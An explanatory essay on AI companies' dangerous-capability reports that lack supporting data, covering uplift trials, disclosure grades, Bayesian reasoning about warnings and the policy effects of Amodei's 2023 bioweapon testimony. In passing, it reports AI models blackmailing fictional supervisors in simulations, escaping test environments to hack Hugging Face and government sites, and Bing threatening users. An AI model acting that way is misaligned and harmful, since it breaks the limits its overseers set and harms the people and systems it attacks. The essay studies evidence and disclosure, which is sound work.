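# Reports of AI danger without supporting data, their effect on policy, and how dangerous-capability findings should be disclosed

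## What counts as a dangerous-capability finding, and as its supporting data

AI companies and researchers often report that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, hack into computers or do other serious harm. Observers disagree about whether these reports mislead lawmakers and the public when most of the evidence stays private.

The models at issue are large general-purpose systems such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model and then test it to learn what it can do, because they do not build in each ability by hand. Barnett and Thiergart observe in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that even after testing, developers sometimes do not know what a model can do. The leading developers now test for dangerous abilities and usually publish the results in a *system card*, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*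 (2025), a proposed standard for such reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues complain that developers often leave out basic facts about how they ran the tests.

A *dangerous-capability finding* is a claim, based on a test or observation, that an AI model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Its *supporting data* are what an outsider needs to check it: the method, the sample sizes, the results with their uncertainty and, where publication is safe, the tasks and records. An *unsupported report* is a published finding, true or not, whose supporting data outsiders cannot examine, either because someone is withholding them or because none exist.

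### Test results, incidents and forecasts

Warnings about AI often combine claims that need quite different evidence. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a short piece from a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, includes within a few lines a test result (in simulations, models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors), an incident (models broke out of test environments and hacked real companies) and a forecast. The forecast came from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that the median AI researcher in one survey sees "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it.

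A test result comes from a task that evaluators set deliberately. They cannot safely ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer exercise that requires some of the same skills. The supporting data are the task, the conditions and the counts, and another team could in principle repeat the test. Success shows only that the model can do the proxy task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model's performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts testers choose, so failure is limited evidence that the model lacks the skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

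An account of an incident describes something nobody planned as a demonstration. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as IBTimes UK recalled in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The supporting data for an incident are logs, dates and the victim's records. Nobody can rerun the event, but there may be a second witness with no stake in the developer's story. One incident proves that such an event can happen but gives almost no idea how often.

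A forecast concerns models that do not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart describe how evaluators usually make one. They pick a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, test today's models for it, and extrapolate. This assumes that the milder ability will appear first, and that it will appear early enough for someone to act on it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. A forecast is therefore not a dangerous-capability finding, although people often give it the same authority. Outsiders can check the forecast's reasoning and, eventually, the forecaster's record.

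Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, offers three questions that help in judging reports of dangerous capabilities: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The guide mostly addresses boasts, such as claims that a model can "reason", but its questions are also meant for claims about risk.

### Uplift, and an invented trial

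Many findings about biological weapons concern *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Suppose ten people bake a soufflé from a cookbook and three soufflés rise. Ten more people use the cookbook and a chatbot, and five rise. The uplift is two more soufflés in ten, regardless of how good the chatbot's recipe looks. If the cookbook group had done just as well, the uplift would be zero.

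The word does not always have this meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI rarely uses the term and, when it does, has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no people.

In a hypothetical trial, a company asks 100 novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for one step of something dangerous. It randomly assigns them to two groups of 50. One group may use only internet search, and the other may also use the company's model. Ten people succeed in the search group and 20 in the model group. The company announces that "the model doubles success".

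That is true, since 40% is twice 20%. The difference between the groups is 20 percentage points. With only 50 people in each, though, luck in who landed where could have moved that figure a good deal, and the standard error measures how much:

- Difference: 20/50 − 10/50 = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20
- Standard error: √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) = √0.008 ≈ 0.089
- 95% interval: 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.089 ≈ 0.20 ± 0.175

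The interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 percentage points. If the company repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The low end means one extra success among 50 novices, and the high end means 19. A government might reasonably ignore an effect of the first size but call an emergency meeting about the second. The result is also fragile. If two of the 20 novices who succeeded with the model had failed, the interval would have run from about −1 to 33 points, and the company could no longer have ruled out that its model made no difference.

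The headline fits many other trials equally well:

| Succeed with search alone | Succeed with the model | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 points | 2 to 38 points |
| 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 2 points | −5 to 9 points |
| 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 20 points | 16 to 24 points |

(The formula is crude for counts as small as those in the middle row, but a better one would not make that trial conclusive.) A reader who has only the headline cannot tell which row describes the actual trial. This is why AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a network of government AI-testing bodies, recommends giving an interval with almost every score. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%.

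Besides the numbers, the headline leaves out what the procedure was, how closely it resembles the dangerous step, how long the novices had, which version of the model they used, and whether its safeguards were on. The reader also does not know whether the company defined success before it saw the results, or measured six outcomes and announced the best one. Some people in the search group may have secretly used a chatbot.

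In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 76 with only the internet, 5 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had AI models. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it, so it doesn't establish that AI fails to help novices or that it doubles their success. Readers can see this because Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and published the counts. They also reported that four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and that excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

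*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine experiment with bacteria. On the first attempt, 1 of the 5 people using the internet succeeded, compared with 3 of the 5 using an AI model. The success rate was three times as high with the model, but the team wrote that the study was too small to yield a statistically significant result.

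The choice of task can matter as much as the number of people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of such studies. In one of them, 57 novices who worked only at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI help. In another, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI help produced no significant gain on the main outcome.

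### Why the data may be missing

Suppose three companies each publish the sentence "our model doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task; we omit details for safety reasons". The first company ran no trial, and its claim is a guess by two of its biologists who spent an afternoon with the model. The second ran a trial with five people in each group, in which one person succeeded without the model and two succeeded with it. The third carefully tested 2,000 people and is keeping the tasks private because they would help a criminal.

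When a company reports a danger without publishing supporting data, it may have no data, weak data, or sound data that it has withheld. Outside readers can't tell which, so they may dismiss a well-supported warning or act on a guess.

Data may also be missing for reasons other than safety. The AAIMES Network recommends withholding part of a test set because published questions end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test because they have already seen the questions. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, so some omissions may be due only to haste.

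A single report can have all three gaps. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early uplift study of GPT-4, cites only one previous study that had compared a model with existing resources such as the internet. For most earlier claims, then, nobody had collected the data that would show uplift. OpenAI's own study had 100 participants in four groups of 25, enough to detect only very large effects. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with access to GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also withheld the list of tasks and the scoring rubric, citing information hazards.

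OpenAI did publish the scores and the statistical method, however, so others could question the result without seeing the dangerous tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had applied an unnecessary statistical correction and so played down a result that should have counted as significant. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the public criticism centred on this correction. He also suggested that the result might overstate the danger, because the participants had looked up information, which is a long way from making a weapon.

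### Information hazards and attention hazards

OpenAI's reason for withholding the tasks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. False alarms also do harm, but they are a different problem because the definition covers only true information.

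An *attention hazard* is the risk that a report will draw malicious people to an idea, even if the idea is already public and the report gives no details. These people have many possible methods to choose from, and a warning about one of them narrows the choice. Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

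The two hazards call for different precautions. The company in the invented trial can reduce the information hazard by deleting its laboratory instructions. But would-be poisoners can still learn from the headline which tool to try, and the only sure way to prevent that is to publish nothing.

### Who can check a finding

A report can disclose everything about a finding, only the headline, or something in between, and it helps to grade the finding by who can check it and when.

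At the highest grade, anyone can repeat the work. The company in the invented trial would publish its procedure, its recruitment rules and the results for each participant, and would keep the same model available so that another laboratory could recruit 100 novices of its own. Few findings about AI fully reach this grade. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not permit replication, because developers often test private versions of a model. For instance, the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues ran without the usual safety classifiers, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment, although they can easily redo the calculations.

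The next grade down is data that a vetted reviewer can examine but the public cannot. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in their own reports. How strongly the statement supports the finding depends on what the reviewer saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of access, from yes-or-no assurances about a company's internal tests to full transcripts of them. In the invented trial, a reviewer with the transcripts could check the count of 20 successes, but one with just the assurances could confirm only that the company says it ran the trial.

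Other findings can be checked later. A company that finds a flaw in widely used software may wait until the flaw is fixed to describe it. Until then, it can publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from the secret document. When the company releases the document, the code proves that it existed at the time of the commitment and has not been changed since. Readers cannot check the finding itself until the details are published.

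The lowest grade is a finding that outsiders can only take on trust. Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for a warning that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. With that many sources, the worry inside the companies is probably real and widespread, but the article gives outsiders no test record to examine and no date by which one will appear.

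## The argument that unsupported reports distort policy

Critics of AI companies have complained for years that regulators take alarming reports on trust. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made an early version of this complaint in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that company laboratories publish "pseudoscientific research reports that misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Among their examples was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which they said outsiders could not test because OpenAI would not describe those data.

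Spelled out, the complaint has four premises:

1. A report claims more than outsiders can check.
2. Lawmakers or the public believe it and act on it.
3. With the supporting data, they would have acted differently.
4. The difference is for the worse.

If all four are true, the report has caused *policy distortion*, meaning that a government has adopted a worse policy than it would have with the data. If any one is false, the report may still be bad science, but it has not distorted policy in this way.

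The usual worry is that a false alarm will lead a government to restrict something harmless. The opposite error is complacency. Lawmakers may disbelieve a true warning because it came without data, or never hear of a worrying result because the company did not publish it. The harm then comes from officials failing to act, so the second premise has to change.

### Checking the report and checking the danger

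When outsiders cannot check a particular report, lawmakers may still be able to check the danger some other way. In September 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluation laboratory, revealed that OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked US and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, also runs its own tests on some companies' models. A senator who distrusts everything OpenAI publishes therefore still has reason to think that AI agents can break into computers.

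Evidence of this kind covers some dangers far better than others. The owner of a hacked website can confirm the hack, but nobody outside the company watched the 100 novices in the invented trial, and evidence of hacking doesn't show whether the model helped them. Outsiders are at a particular disadvantage with the newest models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories are working with models they have not released, which helps to explain why their staff sound much more worried than their customers. The companies may well know something that others do not, but outsiders cannot check what they say without access to those models.

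### What warnings do to belief

Experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether people believe such warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

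Participants who had read headlines about catastrophe rated AI's capacity to cause one 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. These changes are small, and participants still rated AI's present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

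Headlines present claims without supporting data, so the experiments suggest that such claims can shift belief a little. No group saw the data, so the experiments cannot show whether it would have increased or reversed the shift.

Small effects may grow with repetition. According to the theory of social amplification of risk, which *The guarded engagement loop* summarises, news media pass on and magnify warnings, sometimes until the public response is out of proportion to technical estimates of the risk. But warnings of extinction seem to be a poor way to rouse people. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest.

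In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in autumn 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 48% supported pausing development, while 31% wanted it to continue (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said they had followed that news (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

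The warnings may not have caused the worry. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a survey from late 2025 in which 53% of respondents already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The 53% and 63% figures come from differently worded questions, so the gap between them does not measure a change. When Reuters/Ipsos repeated a question, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September sample had 1,277 people, and if the August one was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

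People can also believe AI is dangerous without trusting AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, yet 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Some of the worry comes from older sources, such as *Terminator*, which Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch brought up in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

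Believing that AI is dangerous does not always lead to political action. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Politicians have been at least as reluctant to act. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. Senator Bernie Sanders, who takes the warnings seriously, complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

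This is a serious objection to the false-alarm version of the argument. If loud warnings have produced so little federal law, they cannot have distorted much of it. One reply is that policy includes more than statutes. Senators heard testimony about AI and biological weapons in 2023, and in April 2026 US officials met bank chiefs over one model's hacking ability. State law counts too, and there the missing evidence seems to have contributed to inaction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, while insisting on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". If the dangers behind that bill are real and better data would have persuaded him, the missing data led to complacency.

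None of these experiments and polls isolates the effect of missing data. To do that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same finding, such as "the model doubles success", in different forms. One group would read only the sentence, another would also see the counts and the interval, and another would see a statement from an outside reviewer. They could then compare how many people in each group believed the finding and which policies they supported. Ideally some participants would be legislators, since a survey of the general public is weak evidence about how a Senate committee reads a system card.

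### How far a report should move a reader

A report of danger should change someone's mind less if the developer would readily have published it even if the danger were not real.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. The developer would report it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, perhaps because its tests are loose. Out of 1,000 possible dangers like this one, 100 are real and the developer reports 90 of them. It also reports 540 of the 900 that are not real. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the reader's belief after seeing the report:

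- 90 / (90 + 540) = 90/630 ≈ 14%

Now suppose that outside reviewers check the evidence and stop most of the unfounded reports, so that the developer reports only 5% of the dangers that are not real. That leaves 45 false reports in place of 540:

- 90 / (90 + 45) = 90/135 ≈ 67%

The published sentence could be the same in both cases, but the ratio between the two reporting rates is 90 to 60, or 1.5, without review and 90 to 5, or 18, with it. A reader who mistakes an unreviewed report for a reviewed one will be 67% confident in a claim that warrants only 14% confidence. A reader who is used to unreviewed reports and discounts a reviewed one just as heavily makes the opposite mistake.

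A developer's silence is also evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, and the developer reports 90% of the real ones and, thanks to the reviewers, only 5% of the others. Of the 865 dangers it doesn't report, 10 are real, so its silence lowers the chance that a danger is real from 10% to about 1%. If the developer instead withholds bad news and reports only 30% of the real dangers, 70 of the 925 unreported ones are real, or nearly 8%. A legislator who wrongly assumes that the developer is candid will treat its silence as strong evidence of safety when it is very weak evidence.

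All these rates are assumptions. Readers of a real report have to guess them, and their guesses will depend heavily on what they think of the developer's methods and motives.

### Whether the data would have changed the decision

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that principle, a 14% chance of disaster may often be enough to act on. If a government would do the same thing at 14% as at 67%, the missing data do not seem to have distorted its policy.

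For example, suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would completely prevent the harm. If the harm would cost $20 billion, the safeguard is worth buying whenever the danger is more than 5% likely, so either report is enough to justify it. If the harm would cost $3 billion, the danger must be more than 33% likely, and only the reviewed report is enough.

A bar as low as 5% justifies acting on an unsupported report when nothing better is available, but reports should still include data, because data also expose false reports. In the example of 1,000 possible dangers, assuming that reviewers never reject a true report, a government without the data buys safeguards against all 630 reported dangers and wastes its money on 540 of those safeguards. With the data, it buys 135 safeguards, wastes its money on 45, and is protected against the same 90 real dangers. The data would change its decision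 in 495 of the 630 cases, each time by preventing a wasted purchase.

Price's principle is also difficult to apply to unsupported reports. If a big enough harm lowers the bar for action far enough, anyone can force a government to act by claiming a bigger harm, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. Relying on them is reasonable when they belong to a scientific community with many independent members, but less so when the only experts who have seen the evidence work for the company that published the claim.

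A more cynical objection is that officials ignore data anyway. Price himself tells the story of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Thiokol supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and its engineers had data showing that the seals might fail in the cold. The day before the 1986 launch, they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then gave way when NASA objected. Seven people died. Data do not guarantee a good decision, but they did persuade the managers for a time, and it took pressure from the company's most important customer to change their minds.

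### When a different policy is a worse one

Even if the data would have led to a different policy, whether that policy would have been better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. The emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while the court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. A defender of unsupported warnings can argue that AI is more like the emergency room, because an unnecessary safety test wastes some money, while a missed weapon could kill thousands.

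That defence underrates the harm a false alarm can do. Hanna and Bender's main complaint in Scientific American was that talk of extinction draws regulators away from existing harms, such as wrongful arrests and housing discrimination. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made much the same point to the Associated Press about the warnings of 2026, citing military uses of AI as an example.

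Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms, and their results mostly suggest that it doesn't. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such effect. So ordinary readers seem able to worry about both catastrophe and present harms. But regulators have limited staff and hearing time, and an experiment on individuals cannot measure how regulators divide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulatory attention.

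False alarms also make later reports less credible. In the belief example, the reader assumed that the developer would report 60% of unreal dangers. If several reports turn out to be wrong, the reader might raise that figure to 90%, the same as the rate for real dangers. A report from that developer would then not change the reader's mind, even if it were true. Emergency room doctors also get false alarms, but they can examine the patient. A government that has only the report, and has already spent money on a few imaginary dangers, may be slower to pay for protection against a real one.

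### Waiting for evidence, or requiring it

A lawmaker could respond to unsupported reports by refusing to act until the data arrive. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors recommended something close to this for the most drastic measures in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that policymakers should commit heavily only if the risks first meet a high standard of evidence. They called for research on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Uplift is one measure of it. They also wanted a catalogue of possible policies and a plan for which ones to adopt under which conditions.

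Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wrote their paper partly as an answer to this argument. They accept that evidence is valuable but object that the available evidence is a skewed sample, since companies choose what to release and researchers study what is easy to measure. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that waits for evidence of such failures may be waiting for reports that companies don't intend to publish.

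Casper and colleagues also warn that demands for evidence have often served to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped organise the company's campaign of denial, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see the same pattern in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

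The tobacco precedent fits AI only in part. Both industries produce much of the evidence that regulators would need, but tobacco companies denied a danger, while some AI companies are publicizing one. The list of precedents is also one-sided, because the alarm proved justified in each of these disputes. To judge whether asking for evidence is a bad rule in general, one would also have to count the false alarms it stopped.

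The paper's proposal does not depend on the precedent. It distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including requiring developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments and report serious incidents, and protecting employees who report violations. The public would see redacted versions of the documents that authorities receive in full.

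One objection is that so much paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the documents might lead to stricter laws. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy hardly needs protection from information. This seems right, but it assumes that lawmakers will interpret the documents correctly. If developers had to report test results but not sample sizes, the requirement would produce more headlines like the one from the invented trial.

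The two sides agree more than the tone of the argument suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, and Casper and colleagues mainly fault them for not giving regulators a definite role in these. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a harder line, accepting general preparedness for emergencies but holding that drastic action aimed specifically at AI needs much better evidence. A commenter objected that keeping the status quo is also a decision made under uncertainty. The post's author replied that money not spent on AI can go to another cause backed by solid evidence. This is a good answer for a donor, who can choose among causes, but it is less useful to a legislature that has to decide whether to pass an AI bill.

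### Reasons to sound the alarm, and reasons to keep quiet

Casper and colleagues also accused their opponents of having an interest in the outcome. They wrote that five of the seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. In this dispute, both people who warn of AI danger and people who play it down often face such accusations.

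David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to Daily Sabah, he argues that the company wants regulation to sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said similar things. This is a charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' strategy was to build a "moat" against smaller rivals, with safety as the reason.

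Gary Marcus made a different accusation. In early June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary applications to go public, and Marcus said their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". He thought they were trying to calm a public backlash. He was criticizing their promises of restraint, so even if he is right, it does not follow that they have invented any danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, is also suspicious of the companies but fears they are doing too little. He told the Associated Press that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

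Both companies responded in the same Los Angeles Times article. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That weakens the suggestion that it took up the subject to sell shares, but it does not rebut Sacks's argument, since a company could have wanted favourable rules all that time. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it is expensive.

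Companies also have strong reasons to understate danger. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, helps raise money because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. But the same message frightens customers. Only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll, and several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. Companies have a legal reason for discretion as well. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may one day read the document to a jury. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks their own staff had written down.

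These incentives conflict, but they probably apply to different kinds of statement. A warning that future AI could be dangerously powerful may help a company raise money, while a detailed record of what its current product did in a test could frighten off customers or help someone sue. If so, companies will tend to publish general warnings and withhold the details, which would produce unsupported reports even if the companies were sincere.

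A report can be true or false whatever the company's motive for publishing it. Price advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm, except where they affect the credibility of the advice. Character does matter when a report is unsupported, because a reader who cannot see the data has to estimate how often the company would raise a false alarm or hide a true one. A reader who had the counts from the hypothetical trial could calculate the interval regardless of what the company stood to gain, but would still need some assurance that the company had not made up the counts.

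## Warnings about biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. His evidence was a six-month study of AI models by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. His warning is the longest-running of its kind, and enough time has passed to compare it with later evidence.

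In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei explained that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study examined whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He forecast "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years if progress continued in a straight line and nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

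### What Anthropic published

Amodei told the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any who wanted more. Anthropic published a blog post the next day, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Experts had spent more than 150 hours *red-teaming* the company's model (trying to draw harmful output from it). They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most of the areas they studied but more often in others. Anthropic had also built numerical tests, but it published no scores from them and called the details "highly sensitive".

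In the post, Anthropic also said it thought a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, though this uplift was "likely small today". Its claim was based on the judgement of experts who had seen the model's answers. No experiment had yet measured the difference, and Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among those it still wanted to run.

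Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that Anthropic had hired, gave a fuller account of the work to a Senate forum in December 2023 (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, 2023). His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models answered almost all the questions correctly at least once, and answered some critical ones correctly nearly every time.

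Casagrande also described evidence for the forecast. His team put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions of the model that imitated its performance several months or a year earlier, and these versions did significantly worse. He concluded that a year earlier the team would probably have called the risk low, and that a year later models that could help an attacker might already exist. But he gave no scores, so an outsider cannot tell how much the model had improved.

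A steep improvement matters because gains in accuracy compound over a long task. Suppose a project has eight steps, the model gives correct advice on each one 80% of the time, and the user cannot recognise a mistake. The chance that all eight pieces of advice are correct is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the model improves to 95% on each step, the chance rises to 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A modest improvement on single questions can therefore make an unreliable model fairly reliable over a whole project, which is the sort of change Amodei feared. Because the result depends so heavily on accuracy at each step, a forecaster needs the actual scores. The calculation covers only advice, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

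Two other people qualified the warning that autumn. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor (*Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2023) that a chatbot could not replace the hands-on skill people learn in a laboratory. Anthropic declined to comment when Semafor asked for more about its findings. Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California, spoke at the same Senate forum as Casagrande. In his *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* (2023), he recalled asking one red team after another how much of the models' information was already on the internet. As far as he knew, nobody had compared the two.

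Casagrande largely agreed, calling the lack of any sufficiently large comparison "a major shortcoming of our work so far". He deserves credit for admitting this, but he did so more than four months after the hearing and five weeks after the White House acted.

### How the warning reached the White House

The forecast lost some of its qualifications almost at once. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written testimony beforehand, opened by saying that several witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that it might be sooner (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Amodei then delivered a shorter version of his testimony, in which he repeated that the models filled in steps "incompletely and unreliably" but left out the condition about safeguards (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). Anyone who only listened heard an unconditional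 prediction, although the written text had described only what AI might do if companies and governments failed to respond.

The senators took the warning seriously. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported concern in both parties.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that biological weapons appear in the order's sections on testing models, on what developers must report and on the security of federal data. Developers had to report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also told agencies to fund research only if the recipients bought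 their synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

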